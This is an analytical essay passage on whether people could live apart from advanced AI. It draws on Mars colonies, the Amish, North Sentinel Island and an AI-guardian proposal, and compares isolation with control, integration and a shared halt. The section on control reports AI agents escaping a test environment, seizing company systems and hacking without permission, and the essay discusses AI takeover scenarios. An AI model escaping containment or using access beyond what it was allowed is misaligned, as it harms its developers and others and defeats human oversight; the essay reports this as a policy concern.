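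A colony on Mars might escape a war or an engineered disease on Earth. Nobody on Earth could control a machine there from moment to moment, because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. But a copy of an AI system could travel by radio as easily as any other file, if a computer on Mars accepted it. The colonists would need computers to manage their air and water, and a small settlement would long depend on Earth for supplies and expertise.

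Moving to Mars would not solve the sunlight problem either, because a Dyson sphere inside the planet's orbit would leave it dark. Mars catches about 5.5 parts in a hundred billion of the Sun's output, equivalent to $9 of Arnault's fortune, compared with $77 for Earth. Colonists would therefore be asking the machines to leave them less sunlight, but the machines would have no more reason to agree.

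People could try to go further. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take about 420 years to reach it. If machines set out a century later at 10% of the speed of light, they would arrive nearly 280 years before the ship. Leaving first would help people only if the machines were no faster or didn't want to go to the same place.

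Machines would also be much better suited to space than people, since they don't need air, food or gravity. The separation essay expects them to settle the same orbits and asteroids that human refugees might head for. Korinek thinks that expensive land might eventually "induce machines to settle beyond earth", much as it has led people to build skyscrapers. If distance is to protect anyone, it would make more sense for the machines to leave and people to stay on the one planet where they can breathe, but the machines would have to leave before they had used up too much of it.

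## Who would guard the separation

A community that owns its land still needs someone to enforce its title. Communities that live apart from modern technology today mostly leave this to the country around them. The Amish rely on American courts and legislators, and the people of North Sentinel Island rely on the Indian government, probably without knowing that it exists.

### The Amish

About 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). They have no central authority. Each congregation, usually a few dozen households, sets its own limits on technology and reviews them twice a year before communion.

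Members mainly ask what a device would do to the community, as Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. They worry most about anything that makes a person independent of the others. Someone may hire a driver but not own a car, because hiring keeps him dependent on somebody else. Rules are strictest in schools, looser at home and loosest on distant building sites. Households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s but disconnected them in 1910, after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Families later shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes.

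Mobile phones were harder to judge. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s, and many congregations might have accepted them as telephones without wires. Then phones gained cameras and internet access, and the argument started again. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes one settlement's answer, a bulky "black-box phone" that runs off a car's cigarette lighter and makes calls over the mobile network. It can't send texts or connect to the internet, and a construction crew shares it, so everyone can hear the conversation. Ems also met many people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules.

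Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society, says in an interview quoted by UnHerd that the Amish "use us as an experiment". They watch what a new device does to their neighbours and then decide. An enclave could sensibly copy this method, but it takes time. Amish builders had used mobile phones for about 15 years before the internet changed what accepting a phone involved, whereas an AI system can change that much in the roughly six months between communions.

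The Amish also depend on outsiders for much of their income. According to Elizabethtown College's *Occupations*, most lived on family farms until the 1960s, but in some communities fewer than 10% of households now earn their living mainly from farming. Many make furniture or build houses for non-Amish customers, and in northern Indiana many assemble recreational vehicles in factories owned by outsiders. The Goshen College Bulletin reported in 2004 that non-Amish distributors sell Amish goods across the country. The Amish in turn buy propane, batteries, machine tools and telephone service from outsiders.

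Even so, their numbers rose by 32% between 2017 and 2026, a rate that would double them in about 22 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of them join the church as adults, so a couple with five children adds about 4.25 members to the next generation. An enclave with ordinary American families, at about 1.6 children per couple, would shrink by a fifth each generation even if every child stayed, and by about a third if 85% did. It would need a steady supply of converts.

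### The law that protects them

The Amish owe much of their freedom to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Two Old Order Amish fathers and one Conservative Amish Mennonite father kept their 14- and 15-year-olds at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined them $5 each. The fathers argued that high school would pull their children away from the faith at the age when they needed to learn Amish work and habits.

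The court agreed that the law threatened the community's survival, because if Wisconsin enforced it, the Amish would have to assimilate or move somewhere more tolerant. Against this, the state could show little benefit from another year or two of school, since the Amish taught their teenagers practical trades and had supported themselves for over 200 years.

A community that refused AI probably could not rely on this ruling. The court stressed that it was protecting a religious practice, and that a way of life based on "purely secular considerations" would not qualify. It gave the example of Henry David Thoreau, who rejected the values of his time and went to live alone at Walden Pond. The mountain district's residents worry about schools, crafts and extinction, which makes them much more like Thoreau than the Amish.

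The Social Security exemption is narrower still. The Amish refuse the state pension because they consider it insurance and believe that the church should care for its own members. Congress exempted them from the tax in 1965, but limited the exemption to members of religious sects that had existed continuously since the end of 1950 and provided for their own dependants. Edwin Lee, an Amish employer, then refused to pay the tax for his Amish workers, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1982. Congress later exempted such employers too. Donald Kraybill, an expert on the Amish, explained to The Vindicator that Amish people who work for outsiders must still pay.

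These protections depend on the goodwill of people who aren't Amish. The Amish forbid military service and self-defence, and they rarely hold public office, according to Elizabethtown College's *Government*. A national committee lobbies for them when a law gets in their way. They have done well under this arrangement, but they could not have forced anyone to accept it. Their neighbours have also had little reason to object, because a buggy on the road and a teenager on a farm are almost no burden to other people.

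### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel, a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal, belongs to India. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there, but nobody has been able to count them. They hunt and fish with bows and spears, and they usually threaten or shoot at anyone who lands.

India treats the island as a tribal reserve under a 1956 regulation. Outsiders may not go near it, though accounts of the limit vary between five kilometres and five nautical miles. The authorities patrol the surrounding waters and prosecute people who help others get in. In November 2018 an American missionary, John Allen Chau, paid fishermen to take him there at night, and the islanders killed him. The police arrested the fishermen but left the islanders alone and never recovered the body. In March 2025 another American landed briefly and left a can of cola and a coconut on the beach. Police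 arrested him within days. The patrols don't stop every visitor, but the threat of prison keeps visits rare.

The zone exists mainly to protect the islanders from disease. They probably have little immunity to common infections, and the population of the neighbouring Great Andamanese fell from thousands to a few dozen after Britain colonised their islands in 1858. Indian officials visited North Sentinel with gifts for decades and in 1991 managed to hand coconuts to islanders in the water, but the government stopped the visits later in the 1990s.

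The islanders' arrows would not stop a government that wanted a harbour there. The island has stayed isolated because India, a country of 1.4 billion people, has no great need for the land and its officials think contact would be wrong. Unlike the Amish, the islanders can't hire a lawyer or lobby a legislature if those officials change their minds. People protected by a superintelligence might be in the same position, unable to follow their guardian's reasons or appeal its decisions.

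### Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people are too different for any single society to suit them all. His utopia is a framework in which anyone may found a community and invite others to join, but nobody may force a way of life on others. People try communities and leave the ones they dislike, so communities built on bad ideas lose members. Variety also helps when conditions change, because one community may have kept skills that others lack.

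Within Nozick's libertarian framework, a community may be as strict as its members like. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) points out that a commune inside the framework need not itself be libertarian. A town could therefore ban AI if all its residents agreed.

Nozick accepted that the framework needs a central authority to stop communities from invading each other, settle disputes they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. He asked how people would choose this authority and make sure it did only its job, but set the question aside because he had nothing to add to the usual literature on checks and balances. This gap is serious because the minimal state in the rest of his book resembles a company with a monopoly on protection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that neither competition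 nor any constitution he describes would keep it in check.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander filled in more of the details in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He imagines a wizard who reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group that wants to found a colony. The wizard then sets up a common government, UniGov, with several duties:

- Its army, which all the communities pay for, fights anyone who invades another community.
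- It stops spillovers such as carbon emissions that harm other islands.
- It protects each community from unwanted information and goods, so nobody may bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without them.
- It gives a free ticket out to anyone who wants to leave, and destroys any community that tries to hold people back.

The mountain district's guardian would have to keep foreign companies from offering chatbots to residents, limit the heat and pollution from machines next door, and run an office where residents could ask to leave. Each task requires power over the companies or machines outside the district.

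UniGov's army also has to stay stronger than any one member. Suppose that each community gives a share $s$ of its output to the common army, and that an aggressor could spend a share $m$ of its own output on weapons. The others can outspend it only while its share of total output is below

$$x = \frac{s}{s+m}$$

If $s$ is 2% and $m$ is 30%, the limit is one sixteenth. A community that began with 1% of total output, and grew at 18% a year while the rest grew at 2%, would pass that limit in about 13 years. The others could raise their contributions in an emergency, but they would have to notice in time. If the aggressor's growth came from AI, the others would probably also need their own AI to keep up.

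### Human-only zones and an AI guardian

Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes several possible futures with superintelligence. In one, some territory belongs to machines, some is mixed, and some is human-only, closed to machines of human-level intelligence and to technologically enhanced people. Everyone lives in peace because everyone respects property rights. The people in the human-only zones could not enforce those rights themselves, so they would depend on the machines to keep respecting them. The Amish depend on American voters in a similar way, on a smaller scale.

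In another of Tegmark's futures, people build a superintelligent "gatekeeper" to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence while otherwise interfering as little as possible.

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, an essay by kh, proposes an AI guardian for people who want no AI in their lives. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very rapidly.) Anyone now alive could choose to move to a galaxy where AGI is banned forever, except for the guardian that enforces the ban. They would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Nothing elsewhere in the universe could affect them, and they probably couldn't see it. The guardian would not intervene if they were about to kill themselves with an engineered disease or if they became fascists.

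According to a footnote, the guardian would plausibly have to stay more capable than the galaxy's human inhabitants for ever, since otherwise they might one day build an AI that it could not stop. It would also have to interpret the ban. For example, it would have to decide whether people could add computer parts to their brains, a few at a time, until the parts did most of the thinking, and whether to allow a scanned copy of a human mind. The essay suggests that the answers need not be fixed in advance because the guardian will have to make many subtle judgements anyway. This discretion would give the guardian a great deal of power over what the people in its care become.

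How reliable would it have to be? If it fails with probability $p$ each year, the chance that it lasts $T$ years is

$$(1-p)^T$$

| Length of the ban | Highest failure rate that leaves a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 years | once in about 950 years |
| 1,000 years | once in about 9,500 years |
| 1 million years | once in about 9.5 million years |

No constant failure rate is low enough for a permanent ban, so the guardian would have to keep getting more reliable. The essay considers limiting the ban to 100 or 1,000 years, partly because the term "AI" might not keep its meaning much longer than that.

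The essay puts the chance of people getting such resources at under 1%, because it argues that AI companies will build machines that take power from humanity, and it recommends banning AI instead. Its proposal is mostly a challenge to people who think a self-improving AI would treat humanity well. There may be around ten reachable galaxies for every person alive, so an AI that cared about people could easily spare one for those who want to live without it. Anyone who doubts that an AI would guard that galaxy for a trillion years should also doubt that it would look after everyone else.

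One commenter objected instead that humanity might lose its unity by splitting into millions of galaxies according to how much AI each person wanted. The commenter wanted people to be able to avoid AI without having to leave everyone else.

### The dependence argument

These cases suggest a general argument against isolation as a protection from advanced AI:

1. Lasting isolation needs a guardian at least as strong as anyone outside who might want to end it.
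2. Once advanced AI exists outside, only advanced AI, or people who command it, can be that strong.
3. The isolated side can safely rely on such a guardian only if the AI is aligned or under control.
4. Lasting isolation therefore needs the alignment or control that it was meant to avoid.

The first premise is too strong. A weaker side can survive by deterrence if its weapons can reach something its neighbour values. It can also survive if outsiders are indifferent to it. And a guardian doesn't have to be the strongest party if several rivals would each rather keep a territory neutral than see another take it. The European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 for roughly this reason, and it held until Germany invaded in 1914.

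A weaker premise is easier to defend, namely that isolation can last only if anyone strong enough to end it is unable to reach the isolated society or unwilling to interfere. But deterrence is likely to weaken as the outside's technology improves, and rivals can make a deal over the territory between them. Indifference also depends on what the machines want. People who count on it are betting that AI systems will have harmless aims without having tried to give them any.

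Distance is the best counterexample to the second premise. The galaxy proposal would place its human world so far away that the expansion of the universe would hide everything else from view. No outside force, however strong, could then reach it. But the settlers would still need one advanced AI to carry them there in suspended animation and another to enforce the ban after they woke up.

A government without advanced AI might guard an enclave while people still run the power stations and chip factories that AI depends on, because it could threaten to shut down a company that broke the rules. That would protect the enclave quite well at present. But a government with this much power over AI companies is already controlling them, and if it used that power to stop them from developing AI further, it would be enforcing a halt. It also has to act before machines can run those factories themselves.

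The third premise may seem to ask too much. The Indian government doesn't share the islanders' values and has only a vague idea of what they are, but it follows one rule, to stay away. An AI guardian might likewise need only to respect a border, without understanding or loving the people behind it, and that sounds much easier than giving an AI good values in general. This is the most promising reply to the argument, and it might even justify research on AI systems with narrow and lasting commitments.

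However, the rule is simple for India partly because the islanders can't do much to test it. They will not build a computer or ask for brain implants. A guardian of modern people would have to decide whether smoke from its own side counts as trespass, whether a clever program counts as AI, and whether a 15-year-old at the border really wants to leave. It would also have to keep the same commitment each time it improved itself. Engineers who could build such a machine would have solved a large part of alignment, though perhaps not all of it.

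The argument therefore counts against people who want isolation because they think nobody will manage to align or control advanced AI. If they are right, their enclave has no reliable guardian. The argument does not count against people who simply prefer to live without AI and expect others to keep it safe. They would depend on work they took no part in, but the Amish already rely in a similar way on the protection of an army they will not join.

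### A right to refuse

If isolation depends on other people's restraint, its supporters may want a right to that restraint. Britt Paris (2026), who writes about the internet's infrastructure, argues in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* that AI's spread is not inevitable and that people can decline to take part, alone or together. Paris regards AI mainly as an overpriced product that barely works. The essay makes a political case and does not identify any law that would require employers or governments to respect a refusal.

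The laws that exist are narrow. The European Union's data protection rules let people object, with some exceptions, to decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan, that are made without human involvement. Two Swiss cantons have gone further. In June 2023, 94% of voters in Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life, and Neuchâtel adopted a similar right in November 2024. These rights mainly bind public authorities, so they should help a resident whose tax office accepts only online forms but would probably do little for someone whose local shop has removed its cashiers.

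Shops may matter more than tax offices in maintaining the separation. Avi Bar-Zeev, a designer of virtual-reality systems, expects one group of people to reject AI completely and thinks they may be shut out of things as simple as shopping. Bar-Zeev (2026) fears a permanent split resembling a caste system if both this group and the group that embraces AI grow large.

A right not to use a chatbot costs other people nothing, but a right to be served by a human costs them money, and the cost per visit rises as fewer people use it. A clerk paid for at $60,000 a year adds $10 to each visit when handling 6,000 visits, and $100 when handling 600. Voters might accept that cost for hospitals and courts, as they already do for wheelchair ramps and rural post offices, but they are less likely to accept it for every shop. Refusers could reduce the cost by living near one another and serving themselves,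 which would lead them back to an enclave.

### The right to leave, and children

An enclave that people have freely chosen must let them change their minds and leave. Nozick saw that this raises the question of what they may take with them. A community may have paid for someone's training on the understanding that she would use it at home, and she may have a family to support there. The mountain district would face this problem with every doctor it trained, since a neighbouring hospital might pay her many times as much. The district could reasonably ask her to repay the cost of medical school. If it demanded a share of everything she later earned outside, her freedom to leave would be only formal.

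Children in an enclave never chose to live there. Nozick thought they must somehow learn what other lives are possible, but admitted that their parents might regard that knowledge as the danger they had moved away from. Alexander's answer is a compulsory class in which a UniGov teacher tells every child about the other communities and how to reach the nearest UniGov office. An enclave could run a similar class about AI, but teachers from the enclave would have an interest in making the outside sound worse than it is.

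In *Yoder*, Wisconsin argued that children who left the Amish would be unprepared for life elsewhere. The court called this speculative and said that hard-working people with practical skills would find jobs. Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He thought the courts should ask the children what they wanted, since a child who hoped to become a pianist or an astronaut might lose the chance for good. Only one of the three children in the case had testified about her own views.

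The high share of Amish children who stay does not settle who was right. Many stay because they are happy with the life, but some may stay because they left school at 14, or because they joined the church young and would be shunned for leaving. A child from an AI-free enclave would have a different disadvantage, inexperience with the tools that outside employers use. By the time she grew up, that gap could be much larger than the one or two missing years of school the court was weighing.

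Parents cannot avoid making irreversible choices for their children, such as which language to speak at home and which country to live in. It seems fair to let parents choose an enclave too, if the child can learn about the outside, visit it, and leave at 18 with some money and help. But someone from outside the enclave would have to check that these conditions were met, and parents who wanted strict isolation would have to let that person in.

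The galaxy proposal fails this test badly. Everyone who moves there has chosen to go, but their children will be born where nobody can see or reach the rest of the universe. The guardian could offer each child a way out at 18, but it would then have to tell them about the world their parents had left and carry them there before the expansion of the universe put it out of reach.

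## Isolation compared with control, integration and a shared halt

People who fear advanced AI could also try to keep it under human authority, develop along with it, or stop everyone from building it. If any of these worked, there would be much less reason to live apart from it. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy compared earlier proposals in their survey "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" (2015), including regulation, human enhancement, giving up the technology and building safer machines. The closest proposal to isolation was confinement, which restricts the machine without requiring people to move.

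### Control

The leading AI companies mostly favour control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the current version of their argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argues that refusing to build it would deprive people of enormous benefits, or leave authoritarian governments to build it. But he now thinks that AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up, and that companies must slow down.

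His plan has three steps, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. First, outside evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. Finally, governments would extend the arrangement to the rest of the world, including authoritarian countries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too.

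In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

Developers can't yet reliably control their AI agents. According to Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (a Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race), about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, escaped their test environment this year, took over some of the company's own systems and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Trager adds that Anthropic, Google and several other companies have found their own agents hacking without permission. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports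 that a UN-backed scientific panel warned in September that safeguards were "unravelling".

Critics doubt that more care will be enough. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that no technical way to control machines far smarter than people is in sight. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic sets an example of caution but encourages its rivals to race by racing to superintelligence itself. Control also has to work for every developer whose system could do worldwide damage, because one careless company could undo the work of the others.

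Even perfect control would leave some problems unsolved. A chatbot that does whatever a student asks will write her essay for her. And if a few companies or officials control the machines, everyone else has to trust those people.

### Integration

Supporters of integration think obedience is not enough to ask of machines that learn and act for themselves. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, proposes conditional mutualism. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both species, such as that between bees and flowers. People and AI systems would likewise specialise and supply what the other needs. The conditions are that institutions must keep the exchange fair to both sides, let people reverse it, protect people's mental health and maintain public consent.

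Chakraborty turns this into equations for how people and AI systems affect each other physically, psychologically and socially, and simulates them. In the simulations, both sides do well under suitable governance, and there is almost no domination. With too little or too much governance, one side may come to dominate, the two may get stuck in a relationship that brings little benefit, or development may stall.

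These results depend on people and machines continuing to need each other. A flower that can pollinate itself depends less on bees. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could similarly let economies and governments function without needing people, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people now because voters and shoppers can punish those that treat them badly and, more importantly, because institutions can't run without people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, a government loses little by ignoring its citizens. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their rulers depend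 less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the people who matter to them.

The obvious remedies could make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely on the government for that income, but the government no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising to protect their position. People might be well off for a long time without being able to change anything important.

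Many democracies treat retired people well even though they do little paid work, which one might raise as an objection. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and people still staff the ministries and the police. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another difficulty, that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume AI progress continues without interruption. A crisis or a public revolt might slow it long before people had lost their influence.

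Human enhancement is meant to keep people from falling behind. The essay *A path to human autonomy* recommends keeping AI as an obedient tool while researchers work on brain implants, gene editing and eventually "digital people", minds that run on computers but have human values. Digital people could copy themselves and improve as fast as an AI system, so they could keep a rogue AI in check. The author expects a complete scan of a human brain, down to the connections between its cells, by the mid-2030s, and a working copy of a person perhaps a couple of years later.

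Timing is a serious problem, because somebody would have to hold AI back until the digital people had a head start. The author also worries that digital people who edit their own minds to compete may keep little of the humanity they meant to defend.

Isolation has an advantage over integration here, because the mountain district's council would still need residents to pay taxes, teach and put out fires, and so would have to keep them reasonably content. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that if only some countries give up AI's economic benefits to preserve this dependence, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say. The district could then have a responsive council but a powerful neighbour that isn't accountable to anyone.

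### A shared halt

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the fullest case for a halt that keeps most of today's AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. A system with only one or two of these properties can be a tool. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, but it can't do anything else. Training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, a chatbot model from 2023.

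Aguirre would cap the computation behind any AI system at $10^{27}$ operations in total and $10^{20}$ a second. Few companies make the necessary chips, so inspectors could concentrate on those companies and leave ordinary computer users alone. Developers of systems that combined all three dangerous properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Aguirre thinks people would lose little, since scientists with good tools could still cure diseases, though more slowly. By September 2026 Aguirre was also calling for an immediate halt to recursive self-improvement.

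The idea has gained political support this year. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Two weeks later, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and other American lawmakers had unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, have declared that AI must stay under human control.

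The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have not agreed. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty at present and suggests an international body to set standards instead.

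If they did agree, each would want to know that the other was keeping its word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, limits computing operations because they are easier to define and measure than what a system can do. Bloomington's council had trouble with the same choice. But a limit on operations becomes outdated as programmers find more efficient methods. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, after five years a developer could do with $10^{25}$ operations what now takes $10^{27}$.

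For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how inspectors could check research as well as chips. Research is much harder to monitor, because a few people can do some of it on ordinary computers. *A path to human autonomy* argues that stopping only the largest training runs would speed AI up, because engineers would look for better methods instead.

A halt also becomes less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. In the main example, one country is six months behind when the leader stops. If it began cheating then, it would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts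 cheating later can catch up sooner, in only 5.7 months if it starts at month 24.

As this time gets shorter, the leader has to watch more closely for cheating, which costs more. Once it falls below about 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never have reason to start. Gan compares this with a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause between the United States and China. The numbers describe an invented scenario, but they suggest that a long pause also has to limit the growth of computing power, as the draft treaty tries to do.

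Governments might enforce a halt with threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect countries to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI, first by hacking and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They think fear of such attacks could restrain everyone, as fear of nuclear retaliation does. To make the attacks less deadly, they recommend building data centres far from cities, which might put targets near remote mountain districts.

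### The four compared

| | Isolation | Control | Integration | Shared halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs from others | Outsiders who leave it alone, or a strong guardian | Care from every developer of dangerous AI | Institutions that keep people necessary, or ways for people to keep up | Agreement and inspections in every country that could build the banned systems |
| What it gives up | Most of AI's benefits and some say in how AI develops | Some speed and money | Independence from machines, and perhaps parts of human nature | Whatever only the banned systems could do |
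| Dangers it covers | Dependence, manipulation and lost skills among its members | Accidents, takeover and some misuse | Conflict with machines, and being left behind | Worldwide dangers from AI above the limit |
| How it fails | AI leaks in, the outside overpowers it, or a catastrophe reaches it | One system escapes, or a few people use obedient machines to seize power | Machines stop needing people | Somebody cheats, or better methods make the limit useless |
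| Can people reverse it? | An enclave can rejoin, at a growing cost; a partition might be permanent | Yes, while people can still switch the systems off | Less and less, as institutions or bodies come to rely on AI | Yes, but the restart could be abrupt |

A shared halt is easy to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. It was to last 15 years, and either country could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Russia later suspended its part in a successor treaty, accusing the United States of breaking it. A similar withdrawal clause in an AI treaty would let countries resume AI development because alignment research had succeeded or because they were losing patience.

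In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred warn that if a ban stops people from using AI while research continues, years of new capabilities will arrive at once when the ban ends, with more unemployment and more danger than if people had met them gradually. An enclave that opened up after 20 years would face the same problem.

People can also combine the strategies. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a declaration whose signatories want both an off-switch for powerful systems and a pause on superintelligence. An enclave would benefit from either, because controlled AI would be a safer neighbour and a pause would slow the growth of the gap in power.

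### Harms to users and harms to everyone

How much isolation protects people depends on whether the harm comes from using AI or from living in a world that contains it. People who refuse to use AI avoid becoming dependent on it or being manipulated by a chatbot, but they are still exposed to engineered diseases and war. Aguirre points out that if humanity loses control to AI, every government loses control of its country, including governments that never built any AI.

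Let $B$ be the benefit a person gets from using AI, $H$ the harm she can expect from using it, and $W$ the harm she can expect from other people's AI. If she uses AI, the result for her is $B - H - W$. If she refuses, it is $-W$. The value of refusing is the difference:

$$V = -W - (B - H - W) = H - B$$

Worldwide harm would affect a person equally inside or outside an enclave, so even a justified terror of superintelligence does not by itself give her a reason to move to one.

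Researchers have begun to measure $H$. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over judgements and decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them.

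Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people sending in feedback may have changed over that period. Users also rated these conversations more highly than average, so we can't count on people to avoid them. The researchers could usually tell only that a conversation might do harm, not whether it did.

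Suppose a teacher has about 1,000 conversations a year with an AI system. If one in 1,000 is severe, she would have about one severe conversation a year. If one severe conversation in 50 does lasting damage, her risk is 2% a year. If she would pay $100,000 to avoid that damage, the risk costs her $2,000 a year. She also values the skills and independence she would lose at $1,500, so $H$ is $3,500. The time AI saves her and the improvement in her medical care are together worth $6,000 to her. All these values are invented, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

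| Case | Harm avoided by refusing | Benefit forgone | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher as described | $3,500 | $6,000 | −$2,500 |
| She values her skills and independence at $5,000 | $7,000 | $6,000 | +$1,000 |
| She is ten times as vulnerable to lasting damage | $21,500 | $6,000 | +$15,500 |
| AI becomes worth $20,000 a year to her | $3,500 | $20,000 | −$16,500 |

Refusing to use AI makes sense for people who care a great deal about doing things for themselves, and for people whom a chatbot is likely to harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and the risks were highest in conversations about relationships and health. As AI improves, its benefits may outgrow the harm for most other people. But the harm could increase too, since a more capable system could be more persuasive.

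*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three groups by what they expect. The first group thinks the first country with superintelligence will dominate the others, the second thinks humanity will lose control and probably die out, and the third thinks AI will take over much of people's work without transforming the world order. Isolation would help most if the third group is right, because more of the harm would then come from how people use AI. It would do little to prevent the first two outcomes, which frighten people most.

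### When worldwide harm does not cancel

The cancellation is exact only if an enclave suffers as much as everyone else in a catastrophe. If isolation shields its members from a share $s$ of the worldwide harm, the value of refusing becomes

$$V = H - B + sW$$

Suppose the teacher's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and she values her life at $5 million. Then $W$ is $50,000 a year. Refusing AI cost her $2,500 on balance, so refusing is worthwhile if $s$ is more than 5%. An enclave would only have to save her from more than one catastrophe in 20, which gives people who fear disaster their best argument for isolation.

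An isolated town's protection may not come from refusing AI. A closed border could keep out an engineered disease, and hand-operated valves could keep the water running during a cyberattack, even if residents used chatbots all day. A district that banned AI but let 10,000 commuters cross its border every day would catch the disease at about the same time as everyone else. Neither place would have much protection against machines that tried to take the land itself.

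Isolation could also make a catastrophe more likely, because people who leave lose influence over how AI develops. Amodei asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies usually take an interest in the practice after a few people have done this. Customers can sometimes have the same effect. People who move to the mountain district and give up AI can no longer influence companies by turning down jobs or switching to a safer product.

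A small loss of influence could outweigh the protection. Imagine a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone outside, and suppose that the district would survive it one time in 20. On average, this saves 1,000 of the 200,000 residents:

$$200{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 1{,}000$$

If the residents' withdrawal made the catastrophe more likely by one in eight million, the expected deaths among the world's eight billion people would also rise by 1,000. Most residents would have had no effect on AI anyway, but a few safety researchers might easily have made that much difference.

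The problem could be larger for a country that leads in AI. In one version of Gan's model, two rules that make the leading country's own AI safer increase the risk to the world. They slow the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and its rival can catch up, and Gan assumes that the rival learns only half as much from its safety research. A careful country that stopped building AI might leave the technology to a careless one. This is also Amodei's reason for building AI, and companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in believing this argument.

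Residents of the district could still vote for legislators who favour a halt, and a whole country that refused AI could still sign declarations and treaties. Researchers outside could also compare children in the district with children who had grown up with AI. The comparison would be imperfect because families would have chosen where to live, but it might still reveal a large harm that nobody could see if everyone used AI.

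### Refusing AI in some places only

The teacher doesn't have to refuse everything. Suppose that her loss of $2,500 is the sum of four parts:

| Use of AI | Value of refusing it |
|---|---|
| Medical care | −$4,000 |
| Paperwork | −$2,000 |
| Writing lessons for her children | +$1,500 |
| Advice about her personal life | +$2,000 |
| All four | −$2,500 |

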